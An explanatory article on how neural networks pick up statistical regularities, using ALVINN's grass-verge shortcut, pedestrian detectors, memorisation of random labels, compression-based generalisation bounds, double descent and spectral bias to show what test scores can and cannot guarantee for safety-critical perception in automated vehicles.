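# How neural networks learn regularities from large datasets, and what this means for safety-critical perception

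## How a perception network is trained and what a vehicle needs from it

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following a programmer's rules. It passes an input, such as a camera image, through layers of simple arithmetic units, and the strengths of the connections between those units, called weights, determine the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large collection of examples. Automated cars use such networks for much of perception, which is the task of turning sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where the road runs, what is on it and how those objects are moving. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write in *Deep Learning for AI* that in 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs, and that computer vision researchers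 then quickly dropped their hand-engineered methods.

During training, a network learns regularities, which are any statistical patterns in the data that help predict the answer, whether or not a person would call them relevant. Learning such patterns led to both the success and the best-known failure of one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle on public roads.

### ALVINN and the grass verge

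Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted van by camera. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes a network with a 30-by-32-pixel input image, four intermediate ("hidden") units, and 30 output units that stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. That is a tiny network, with fewer than 4,000 weights. Once the network had trained on about four minutes of human driving, the van could drive itself at up to 55 miles per hour on the same kind of road.

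One of these networks learned from two miles of divided highway. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, explains what it took from them. The median on the left was grass the whole way, and in the camera image the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The larger the triangle, the further left the van stood and the more it had to turn right. Training therefore put heavy weights on the pixels in the upper corners, while the network largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. It drove for about four miles. Then the van reached a bridge, where a concrete barrier took the place of the grass, and it swerved so hard that the safety driver had to take over. (Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of a 2016 feature in Nature, sets the episode in city streets, but the thesis has a highway.)

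Pomerleau also measured the effect on still images. On 32 test images that showed a guardrail on the left, the average steering error was more than double that on the full test set of 180. He first tried adding random speckle to the training images, but this made the network rely on the grass even more, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. Altering whole patches of the image worked better. On three out of four presentations, the software added or recoloured one patch of uniform brightness, usually towards an upper corner, so that the edges of the picture no longer predicted the steering. The new network relied mainly on the painted line at the left of the lane. It crossed the bridge, and its best run lasted 21.2 miles, until the road changed width. Two runs alone are weak evidence, but the still-image test and the pattern of weights support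 the same conclusion.

### Training a pedestrian detector

Modern perception networks are much larger than ALVINN, but they are trained by a similar procedure. A pedestrian detector, for example, finds people in a camera image. Its developers start with a large set of street images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person. These boxes are the labels. For each of many candidate regions in an image, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the region contains a pedestrian. At the start of training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

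To improve them, the developers need a number for how bad an answer is, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the correct answer. If a region does contain a pedestrian and the score is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if the score is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training tries to make the average loss over all *n* examples small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

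Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the network, w its weights and ℓ the loss on one example. An algorithm known as backpropagation works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L(w), and each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Gradient descent takes many steps, each with a small step size η. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images instead of the whole collection.

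Nothing in this procedure refers to people. It refers to pixels, boxes and a number to reduce. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on a pavement, then paving lowers the loss just as legs and heads do, and the weights will come to reflect both. (Researchers call a cue of this kind a shortcut when it stops working under the conditions that matter.)

How many such patterns a network can learn depends on its flexibility, or capacity, which is the range of input-output functions it can represent and reach by training. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* attributes the success of networks on huge datasets to this flexibility, which lets them learn their own low-level features. But flexibility also means that many different functions fit the same examples equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any five points, so a method that always returns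 the smoothest one has a preference that does not come from the points. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one such function over another. The inductive bias of neural networks differs from that of other methods, so a function that is simple for a network to express may be complicated for a collection of decision trees.

The developers care about generalisation, which is how well the trained network performs on inputs it did not train on. A low training loss does not establish that the network generalises well, since a flexible enough network could reach it by fitting each example separately. So they keep a test set of labelled images out of training.

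### What a test score measures

Estimating a detector's error from a test set is simple, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* points out, because the detector is fixed before it is run on the test images. Its error can then be estimated as an average over a random sample. Suppose it misses 500 of 10,000 independently drawn pedestrians. Its estimated miss rate, the share of real objects that it fails to report, is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The training images would not give a reliable estimate, because the detector's weights depend on them. A test set can also become unreliable if a team compares hundreds of detectors on it and keeps the best, because the choice of detector then depends on the test images. Teams usually choose between models on a third, separate set, though the textbook acknowledges that the line between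 this set and the test set is blurry in practice.

All of this assumes that the training images, the test images and the images in use come from the same probability distribution. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University make the dependence explicit. The expected loss of a fixed rule f is

R = ∫ p(x) [ ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) dy ] dx

where p(x) describes which scenes occur and how often, and p(y|x) describes which label goes with a given image. If either changes, so does R, although not one weight has moved.

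Without an assumption about how the test distribution and the new one are related, there is no limit to how far accuracy can fall. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with cats and dogs. If the images stay the same but every label swaps, a classifier that was right 99% of the time is now wrong 99% of the time, and inspecting the incoming images cannot reveal the change. Nobody expects such a swap on the road, but the example shows that a test score alone proves nothing about accuracy on a different distribution.

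A common assumption is that the correct output for a given image stays the same and only the mix of scenes changes. Developers can then correct the test score by weighting each example by q(x)/p(x), where q is the distribution of images on the road and p is their distribution in the data. If night scenes are ten times as common on the road as in the test set, for example, each night image counts ten times. The correction fails for scenes that occur on the road but are missing from the data, such as ALVINN's bridge. For these scenes p(x) is zero, so the weight is infinite and there is no example to apply it to.

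Pedestrian detectors can do poorly even after a small shift in the data. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that leading detectors scored well on the datasets they were trained on but poorly on others. A general-purpose object detector, with no design choices specific to pedestrians, did much better on the other datasets, which suggests that years of tuning to the popular benchmarks had caused some of the drop. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) found poor transfer even between two driving datasets with very similar camera position, image resolution and geography.

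Broader training data does help. *CityPersons* (2017), which introduced one of those two datasets, compared detectors across several test sets and found a clearly lower average miss rate when they were trained on its own images. It attributed this to the size and variety of the collection and the quality of the boxes. The comparison was not independent, but the result fits the statistics, because a wider collection leaves fewer scenes without examples. Broader data does not eliminate the problem, since the poor transfer reported in 2022 involved this same dataset.

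### From detection to driving

A detector does not drive a car. In the conventional, modular design it is one link in a chain:

- Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) record the scene.
- Detection: networks mark the objects in each frame.
- Tracking: software links the marks from one frame to the next, so that a pedestrian becomes a single object with a position and a velocity.
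- Prediction: the system estimates where she will be over the next few seconds.
- Planning: it chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of her, which a controller then turns into steering and braking.

Engineers can test each stage separately. After a crash, they can often tell whether the system never detected the pedestrian or detected her and braked too late. The hand-overs between stages are the weak points, because each stage works only with what the previous one passed on. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner cannot account for that person, and if a bounding box jumps between frames, the tracker calculates a false velocity.

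An end-to-end system replaces several or all of these links with one network that learns to go from sensor data to a driving decision. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes an early example, a network that took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction of travel. More recently, Tesla has described the city-driving part of its driver-assistance software, from version 12 in 2024 onwards, as a single end-to-end network. In some intermediate designs, engineers train the stages together but keep readable outputs between them, such as a list of detected objects. A merged system without those outputs avoids losing information in hand-overs between stages, but it gives engineers no place to check whether it registered a pedestrian.

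End-to-end training on human driving needs no separate labelling, because the driver's own steering supplies the labels. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the examples never show how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra versions in which the van appeared to be off centre, and computed the steering that would bring it back. On a 100-metre stretch of bicycle path, a network trained without these extra images soon drove off the right-hand side, having trained last on a long right turn. With the extra images, and a store of older examples to keep the training varied, the van followed the whole stretch, averaging 2.7 centimetres right of the centre with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres. Without them, the same-distribution assumption had failed in a way peculiar to control, because the network's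 own small errors carried the van into scenes that its training had not included.

No developer can train for every road, so developers usually state an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend the system to work. Pomerleau did something roughly equivalent with ALVINN, training separate networks for different road types and using a map to favour the two-lane network on two-lane highways. But a domain described in words can include situations that the training data doesn't cover. For example, "divided highways by day" includes bridges. The network that swerved was operating within any reasonable description of its domain, but in a situation missing from its training data.

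### Why perception errors on the road are different

If a photo app mistakes a statue for a person, nobody is hurt, and the reverse mistake is no worse. On a road the two errors have very different costs. A false alarm means needless braking, which is unpleasant and occasionally causes a rear-end collision. A miss can kill someone. Suppose a detector gives a probability p that a pedestrian is ahead, and write C for the cost of each error. Braking is the better choice when p × C(miss) exceeds (1 − p) × C(false alarm), that is, when

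p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake when the probability of an object is about one in a thousand, assuming the detector's scores are reliable as probabilities. But almost any detector would stop the car constantly at that threshold, so developers set a higher one and accept some misses.

The rate at which images arrive makes this harder. ALVINN processed 15 images a second, or 54,000 an hour. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 miles per hour covers about five feet per image, and an error in one image out of 10,000 would occur about five times an hour. Whether these errors matter depends on whether they are isolated or persist. Tracking can bridge a single missed frame, because the pedestrian is also there in the moments before and after it. Tracking helps less when the cause of the error lasts,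 as it did with the barrier that confused ALVINN, which stayed in view for as long as the van was on the bridge.

An average over test images also doesn't show where the misses are. In an invented example, two detectors are tested on 10,000 pedestrians, 9,900 in daylight and 100 on unlit roads at night. The first detector misses 99 by day and 40 at night, and the second misses 150 by day and 5 at night. The first has the lower overall miss rate, 1.39% against 1.55%, but it misses eight times as many pedestrians at night.

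Training has the same problem, because the loss is also an average. Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive with some bridges in it would have fixed his network. Grass is a good guide to steering over many miles of highway, so a network can lower its total error by using the grass almost everywhere, even if it makes large errors on the few images without it. He also considered penalising large errors more heavily, or training only on images where the network and the driver disagreed. Either change would give rare scenes more influence, but it would also push the network to copy the driver's lapses of attention. Both methods would still require the van to meet at least one bridge during training.

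## Why networks that can fit random labels still generalise

A network could reach a low training loss by memorisation, which means fitting an example in a way that depends on having seen it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers can memorise an entire dataset. They replaced every training label with a random one, so the pictures had no connection to their labels, and trained the networks with the same settings as for the real labels.

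The experiments used two sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. The runs with random labels used no regularisers, which are techniques for discouraging a network from fitting noise. All errors below are percentages.

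| Network and dataset | Test error, true labels, with regularisers | Test error, true labels, without | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 10.95 | 14.25 | 0.00 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 18.78 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 46.65 | 47.61 | 0.00 | 89.52 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 22.16 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

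The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. They also fitted images of pure noise, and did so faster than they fitted real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do.

Regularisers improve generalisation, but they cannot be the main reason networks generalise. Common ones are weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and augmentation, which adds cropped or recoloured copies of the images. Removing them raised the test error on ImageNet by 18 percentage points to 40%, which is still far better than chance with a thousand classes. Even with dropout and weight decay switched on, the ImageNet network fitted 91% of its random labels. With weight decay on, however, AlexNet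 failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

### Why bounds based on capacity stopped helping

Statistical learning theory had traditionally limited the gap between training and test error by measuring the capacity of the whole set of functions that a method can choose from. One such measure is Rademacher complexity. It gives each of the n training examples a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1 and asks how well the best function h in the set H can match those labels on average:

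Rademacher complexity = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the set contains a function for every possible labelling, this measure equals 1, its maximum. The resulting bound allows the test error to exceed the training error by 100 percentage points or more, so it rules out no possible test error. The VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way, gives no useful bound for the same reason.

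The small Inception network reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 both with the true labels and with random ones. The architecture, number of images and training algorithm were the same, but the test error was 14% with the true labels and 90% with the random ones. Any valid bound on test error that uses only those shared facts, whatever complexity measure it relies on, must allow for 90%, so it cannot explain the 14%. A useful bound has to depend on the data or on which function the training found.

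A somewhat smaller network would have had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 pixels square, that is about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

### A linear model that fits noise harmlessly

The same behaviour appears in a linear model small enough to solve by hand, used in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022). Each example has two inputs that matter. A common input, +1 or −1, agrees with the correct label in every example. A private input is non-zero for that example alone, like a smudge in only one photograph. In a slightly simplified version, its non-zero value is always 1. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results,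 and the sign of the total is its answer.

With n examples there are n + 1 weights and only n equations, so infinitely many settings fit the training data exactly. One of them gives the common input zero weight and stores each label in a private weight, which would be pure memorisation and useless on a new example.

Gradient descent finds a different solution. If all the weights start at zero, every step adds multiples of the training inputs to them. The only exact fit of that form is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. With four correctly labelled examples, all four move the common weight in the same direction, while only one example changes each private weight. The common weight ends at 0.8 and the private weights have a size of 0.2. A new example's private input has a weight of zero, so the output is +0.8 or −0.8, with the correct sign.

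Now suppose that k of the n labels are wrong. If c is the common weight, each correctly labelled example needs a private weight of size 1 − c to make up the difference, and each wrongly labelled one needs 1 + c. The sum of squares is

c² + (n − k)(1 − c)² + k(1 + c)²

and it is smallest when c = (n − 2k)/(n + 1). With 100 examples and 10 wrong labels, c is about 0.79. The model fits all 100 labels exactly, including the wrong ones, by giving each mislabelled example a private weight of size 1.79. On new examples those private weights have nothing to act on, so every answer is correct. Researchers call this benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data perfectly and still predicts well.

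If the labels are random, about half of them are wrong, and c is close to zero. The model again fits the training set exactly, but entirely through private weights, and its answers on new examples are no better than chance.

Inputs in real images are not so neatly separate, so fitting noise usually does some harm. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, in which the noise clearly hurts but predictions stay roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, in which they are wrong nearly everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still reached zero training error, but test error climbed steadily with the share of random labels, which looks more tempered than benign. For a pedestrian detector, this means that a few badly drawn boxes in a large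 training set need not ruin its accuracy, but they still reduce it.

### What memorising networks do on new images

In the linear model, a memorising solution makes no prediction for new examples, but real networks always make one. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, varying only the random starting weights. By the end of training, all 20 gave nearly identical predictions on the training images. On new images, their accuracy stayed near chance, and as training went on, each network became more confident while its predictions diverged further from the others'. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both the training images and new ones.

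The networks disagree on new images, so they cannot all be memorising by finding the most similar training image under a shared measure of similarity and copying its label. The linear model suggests a possible reason for the disagreement. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs, so a network's output on new images can still depend on its random initial weights in other directions.

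The networks do not store each label in isolation, though. Under one set of training settings, the larger the dataset, the fewer times a network had to see each image before it fitted 95% of the random labels. The curve that Attri and Guth fitted to their results drops from about 59 viewings per image with 3,125 images to about 36 with 50,000, even though one image's random label carries no information about another's. They could not identify the cause, and they tested only small networks on one dataset.

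Networks that memorise random labels may also learn real regularities in the images, even if they combine them into wrong answers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of network on data with varying shares of random labels, then classified new images using the activity of a single layer instead of the network's final output. They found the directions that the layer's activity tended to take for each class, and assigned each image to the class whose directions were closest. With one exception, every network had at least one layer that gave markedly better accuracy on the true labels than the network itself, even when the corrupted labels were used to define the classes.

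### Double descent

In many models, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of weights grows, a pattern known as double descent. The older advice was to use a model just flexible enough for the data, because one with too few weights cannot represent the regularities and one with too many fits the noise. This reasoning explains the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall.

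Lavie and colleagues show this by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth function, gradually allowing more terms. Test error falls, rises to a peak where the number of terms equals the number of samples, then falls again. At the peak, the model has just enough weights to fit every sample, and only one setting of those weights does so.

An invented example shows why that is the worst point. Two training examples have the same useful input, and the correct output for both is 1, but noise has changed their labels to 1.5 and 0.5. The only other input is weak, at +0.05 in the first example and −0.05 in the second. With two weights and two examples, only one solution fits both labels, and it has a weight of 10 on the weak input. On a new example, where the weak input is again +0.05 or −0.05, the output is wrong by 0.5.

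If the model instead has 100 weak inputs of the same size, each with opposite signs in the two training examples, it can still fit both labels exactly. The minimum-norm solution uses all 100 inputs, with weights of size 0.1. On a new example with random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.05. The extra weights make the model more flexible and also reduce the error caused by the noise by a factor of ten.

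This works only if the smallest weights go with the right kind of function. In the polynomial example they do, because the terms are Legendre polynomials with their usual scaling. A tenth-degree term needs 21 times the squared weight of a constant to contribute as much, so the minimum-norm fit uses low-degree terms where it can and high-degree terms for what is left over. This helps when the target function is smooth. Lavie and colleagues found that, well past the peak, test error hardly depended on the exact number of terms.

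Double descent can also appear over the course of training. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest fitted the correctly labelled images during its first 100 passes through the data. Its test loss then rose until about pass 7,000, as it fitted the wrong labels too, and fell again afterwards. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time, so fitting all the noise is not enough to cause a second fall.

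Minimum norm is not a general measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear method to images of handwritten digits, first using the raw pixels and then after applying a standard filter. The filter halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

### A bound that depends on compression

Compressed size is a better candidate for that measure. The idea behind it is old. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) puts it, a simple explanation that fits the observations is less likely to do so by accident. There are few short descriptions, so it is very unlikely that any of them would match a million random labels.

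To turn this into a bound, give every function h a prior weight P(h) before looking at the training data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that one fixed function's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The proof then allows each function a failure probability of δ × P(h), so functions with more prior weight get a larger share of δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × P(h) and solving for ε gives the square root above. Since the prior weights add up to at most 1, the chance that the bound fails for at least one function is at most δ.

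Compression supplies the prior. If a chosen file format can store a function in b bits, give it a weight of 2^(−b), which makes ln(1/P(h)) equal to 0.693 × b. (No file may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. Avoiding that costs a few dozen extra bits.) Take a million training images and δ = 0.05. A model that compresses to 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes, has a gap of at most

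√[ (69,315 + 3) / 2,000,000 ] ≈ 0.19

So if its training error is zero, its true error is below 19%, with 95% confidence. A model with 25 million weights stored at 32 bits each takes 800 million bits, and the same formula gives a gap of about 16.65 between training and true error. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless. But the bound depends on the model's compressed size, so the same 25 million weights could have a useful bound if they compressed well enough.

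A network that fits random labels cannot pass this test. There are 10ⁿ ways to label n images with ten classes, so for almost all of them, any function that reproduces the labels takes about 3.3 bits per image to describe. The bound on the gap is then about 1.07, whatever the size of the dataset. The bound therefore distinguishes networks that learned from those that only memorised, which the capacity measures could not do.

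The bound is still loose for a network of realistic size. To guarantee a gap of 5 percentage points from a million images, the model would have to compress to about 7,200 bits, less than a kilobyte. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports a much better result from a refined version of the bound. Lotfi and colleagues used it in 2022 to prove that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights had an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The compression bound is meant to explain why learning worked. It is a poor tool for certifying a product, and an engineer who only wants to know the error would do better with a test set.

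Researchers can also estimate a network's complexity without compressing its file. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, imagine a sender transmitting the training labels to a receiver who already has the images and the untrained network. Both train the network on the first block of labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, and so on. Better predictions make the message shorter. The total message length, minus the length needed to encode the labels with the fully trained network, measures how much the network had to learn. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this measure had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. We would expect this from the theory, but it does not prove that compression causes generalisation.

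### Does generalisation need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple, and they held the same view in an extended paper five years later. Wilson disagrees, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He says that compressed size provides this measure and that the bounds behind it are decades older than modern deep learning.

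Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, in which a method allows even complicated functions but prefers the simpler ones that fit the data. He illustrates it with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its degree. The polynomial returns more or less a straight line when the points lie on one, but it also fits pure noise. It therefore behaves much like the image classifiers, although it isn't a neural network. Wilson also repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, and gets the same steady decline in accuracy. He points out that double descent was in the literature by 1989.

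Researchers have proposed different explanations for a neural network's preference for simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes it to the fact that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. The guarantee it derives assumes that training picks almost evenly among the settings with zero training error. Chatterjee and Zielinski instead credit gradient descent, which averages over the examples and so favours changes that help many of them at once, as in the linear model. Wilson cites an experiment as evidence that gradient descent is not the full explanation. Researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss, and it generalised about as well as one trained in the usual way. This method is far too slow for practical use, so the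 experiment is weaker evidence about large networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks compress better.

A different objection is that a preference for simplicity cannot explain generalisation on its own, because the preference also has to suit the data. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) accept that training favours smooth, low-norm functions, but ask why these functions generalise. They answer that natural images have a particular structure. Brightness changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, and this pattern looks statistically similar at different scales. Classical theory, which allows for any probability distribution, leaves this structure out. Batterman and Woodward expect networks of the current kind to do badly on data without it.

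A referee replied that any helpful feature of the data can be redescribed as a restriction on the functions that the network effectively uses. That may be so, but a perception engineer would find it more useful to know which kinds of data the restriction will suit, and the redescription does not show this.

Wilson is right on the narrow point that compressed size distinguishes learning from memorisation, and Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure that could. But it does so only after training, when the network can be compressed. It does not predict that training will find a compressible network, or that the images will allow one. Yang and colleagues write in 2026 that researchers still debate whether this kind of reasoning applies to networks with far more weights than examples.

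### What the guarantees assume

The bound requires n independent examples, but driving images are rarely independent. At 15 images a second, a million images is less than 19 hours of driving, and each one looks much like the one before. If every run of 100 consecutive images counts as one independent example, then n is 10,000. The bound on the gap for the 100,000-bit model then rises from 0.19 to about 1.86, which is too large to guarantee anything.

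More data can fix that. But every bound discussed here, like a test score, applies only if new images come from the same distribution as the training images. A small gap therefore gives no assurance about how the network will perform in fog if the training images had none.

A bias towards simplicity does not prevent a network from learning shortcuts, and it can even encourage them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it minimised the total number of bits needed to describe its function and correct its predictions. When data are scarce, a shortcut can have the lowest total because it takes so few bits to describe.

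ALVINN's reliance on the grass verge was a shortcut of this kind. The network had fewer than 4,000 weights, so it would have fitted into 128,000 bits even at 32 bits per weight. With a million independent training images of grass-lined highway, the bound would have kept its steering error rate on such highways within about 0.21 of the rate in training. The bound would have been correct, but it would not have covered errors on a bridge without grass.

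## Which regularities are learned first, and what more data adds

ALVINN's grass verge was a simple regularity, and networks tend to learn those first. They learn more complicated ones later in training, or only once the dataset is much larger. They also learn rare ones late, which matters for driving because unusual scenes can be dangerous.

### Smooth functions before rapidly varying ones

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves from 200 evenly spaced points. The slowest wave had 5 cycles between 0 and 1, and the fastest had 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and fitting the fastest wave would have lowered the loss far more. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias.

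Frequency here is a property of the function and is separate from fine texture in a photograph. A low-frequency function gives similar outputs for similar images, while a high-frequency function can give a different output after a small change to the image.

The same team then trained a network on handwritten digits from two classes, after adding a wave-like error to the correct answers. When the error varied slowly from image to image, the network learned it along with the digits, which made it less accurate. When the error varied quickly, the network's loss on the correct answers fell early in training, then rose later as it began to fit the error too.

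In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class, so a smoother function is not always better. A pedestrian detector needs something similar, because its output should stay stable under small changes to a pedestrian but change sharply between a pedestrian and a lamp post.

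### Why gradient descent works in this order

The reason lies in how training on one example affects the others. Let rᵢ be the error on training example i, meaning the network's output minus the correct one, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One small step of gradient descent then changes all the errors together:

r ← (I − ηK) r, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

I is the identity matrix, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the rate at which the output on example i changes with each weight. Kᵢⱼ therefore measures how far a step on example j moves the output on example i. The eigenvectors of K are combinations of errors that shrink without changing their proportions. Each step multiplies such a combination by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so combinations with large eigenvalues shrink fastest.

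Two nearly identical images might have K equal to 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, each correction helps the other, and λ is 1.9. If one output is too high and the other equally too low, the corrections nearly cancel, and λ is 0.1. With η = 0.5, the shared error drops below 1% of its starting size in 2 steps, while the opposite errors take 90. A rapidly varying function gives different outputs for neighbouring inputs, so learning it requires removing this slower kind of error.

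Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits up in this way for networks with very many weights, and that each direction converges at a rate set by its eigenvalue. K hardly changes during training in such networks, but this is not true of every network in practice. Rahaman and colleagues offered a further reason, which is that high frequencies require large weights and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually. High frequencies also need precise weights. Small random changes to a trained network's weights damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones.

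The eigenvalues may explain only part of the learning order. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order with L-BFGS, an algorithm that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss and should therefore speed up learning in the slow directions.

### Simple patterns before noise

If a network memorised each training example separately, all examples should be about equally hard. To test this, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network 100 times, each time for one pass through the data with different starting weights and a different order of examples. They counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, whereas with images of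 pure noise, the counts varied between examples no more than chance would predict.

The easy examples presumably fit patterns that many images share. Random labels on real images gave slightly more variation than chance, which suggests that the network used some shared patterns even there. Networks trained on noise also learned less smooth functions, since a search could find small alterations that changed their predictions on many more images.

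Attri and Guth's fitted curves also show that shared patterns reduce the number of times a network needs to see each image. On very large datasets, the curves level off at about 10 viewings per image with true labels and about 35 with random ones. Arpit and colleagues found that their networks needed more passes to fit a larger dataset containing noise, whereas Attri and Guth generally found that theirs needed fewer. Both results could be right, because the networks were different, and one close to the limit of what it can memorise would be expected to need more passes as the dataset grows.

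A larger network is sometimes the better choice when the training data contains noise. On handwritten digits, Arpit and colleagues got the best accuracy from larger networks when some of the training examples were noise. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it learned from the real examples, much as the private weights did in the linear model.

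### Average colours before shapes

The simplest statistics of a class of images are its means, which give the average brightness and colour at each pixel. The covariances are the next simplest, and describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Patterns among three or more pixels, known as higher-order correlations, carry more of the information about shape. Batterman and Woodward argue that a network needs these patterns to tell one class from another.

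In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) built three imitations of CIFAR-10 to find out when a network starts using each kind of statistic. The crudest contained random images with the right means and covariances for each class but no other structure. The other two, made by image-generating networks, were progressively more realistic. They trained the same network from the same starting weights on each imitation and on the real photographs, and always tested it on real photographs.

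For the first 50 steps, the network trained on the featureless images did as well as the one trained on real photographs. So in those 50 steps, the network trained on photographs learned nothing useful from them beyond means and covariances. Networks trained on the two better imitations did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. With 128 images per step, 50 steps is about an eighth of one pass through CIFAR-10, and 2,000 steps is about five passes. A network pretrained on ImageNet learned in the same order, but faster.

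A model can come to depend on higher-order statistics without its function becoming more complicated. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron, which can only separate two classes with a straight boundary. The direction of that boundary depended first on the class means, then on the covariances as well, and finally on higher-order statistics.

Matching test scores are indirect evidence, because two networks can score equally well for different reasons. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited images of one class, changing the pixels as little as possible, until their means and covariances matched those of another class, so an aeroplane could have the colour statistics of a frog. After about 1,000 training steps, one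 type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to these edits. The pattern was almost the same in larger and smaller networks.

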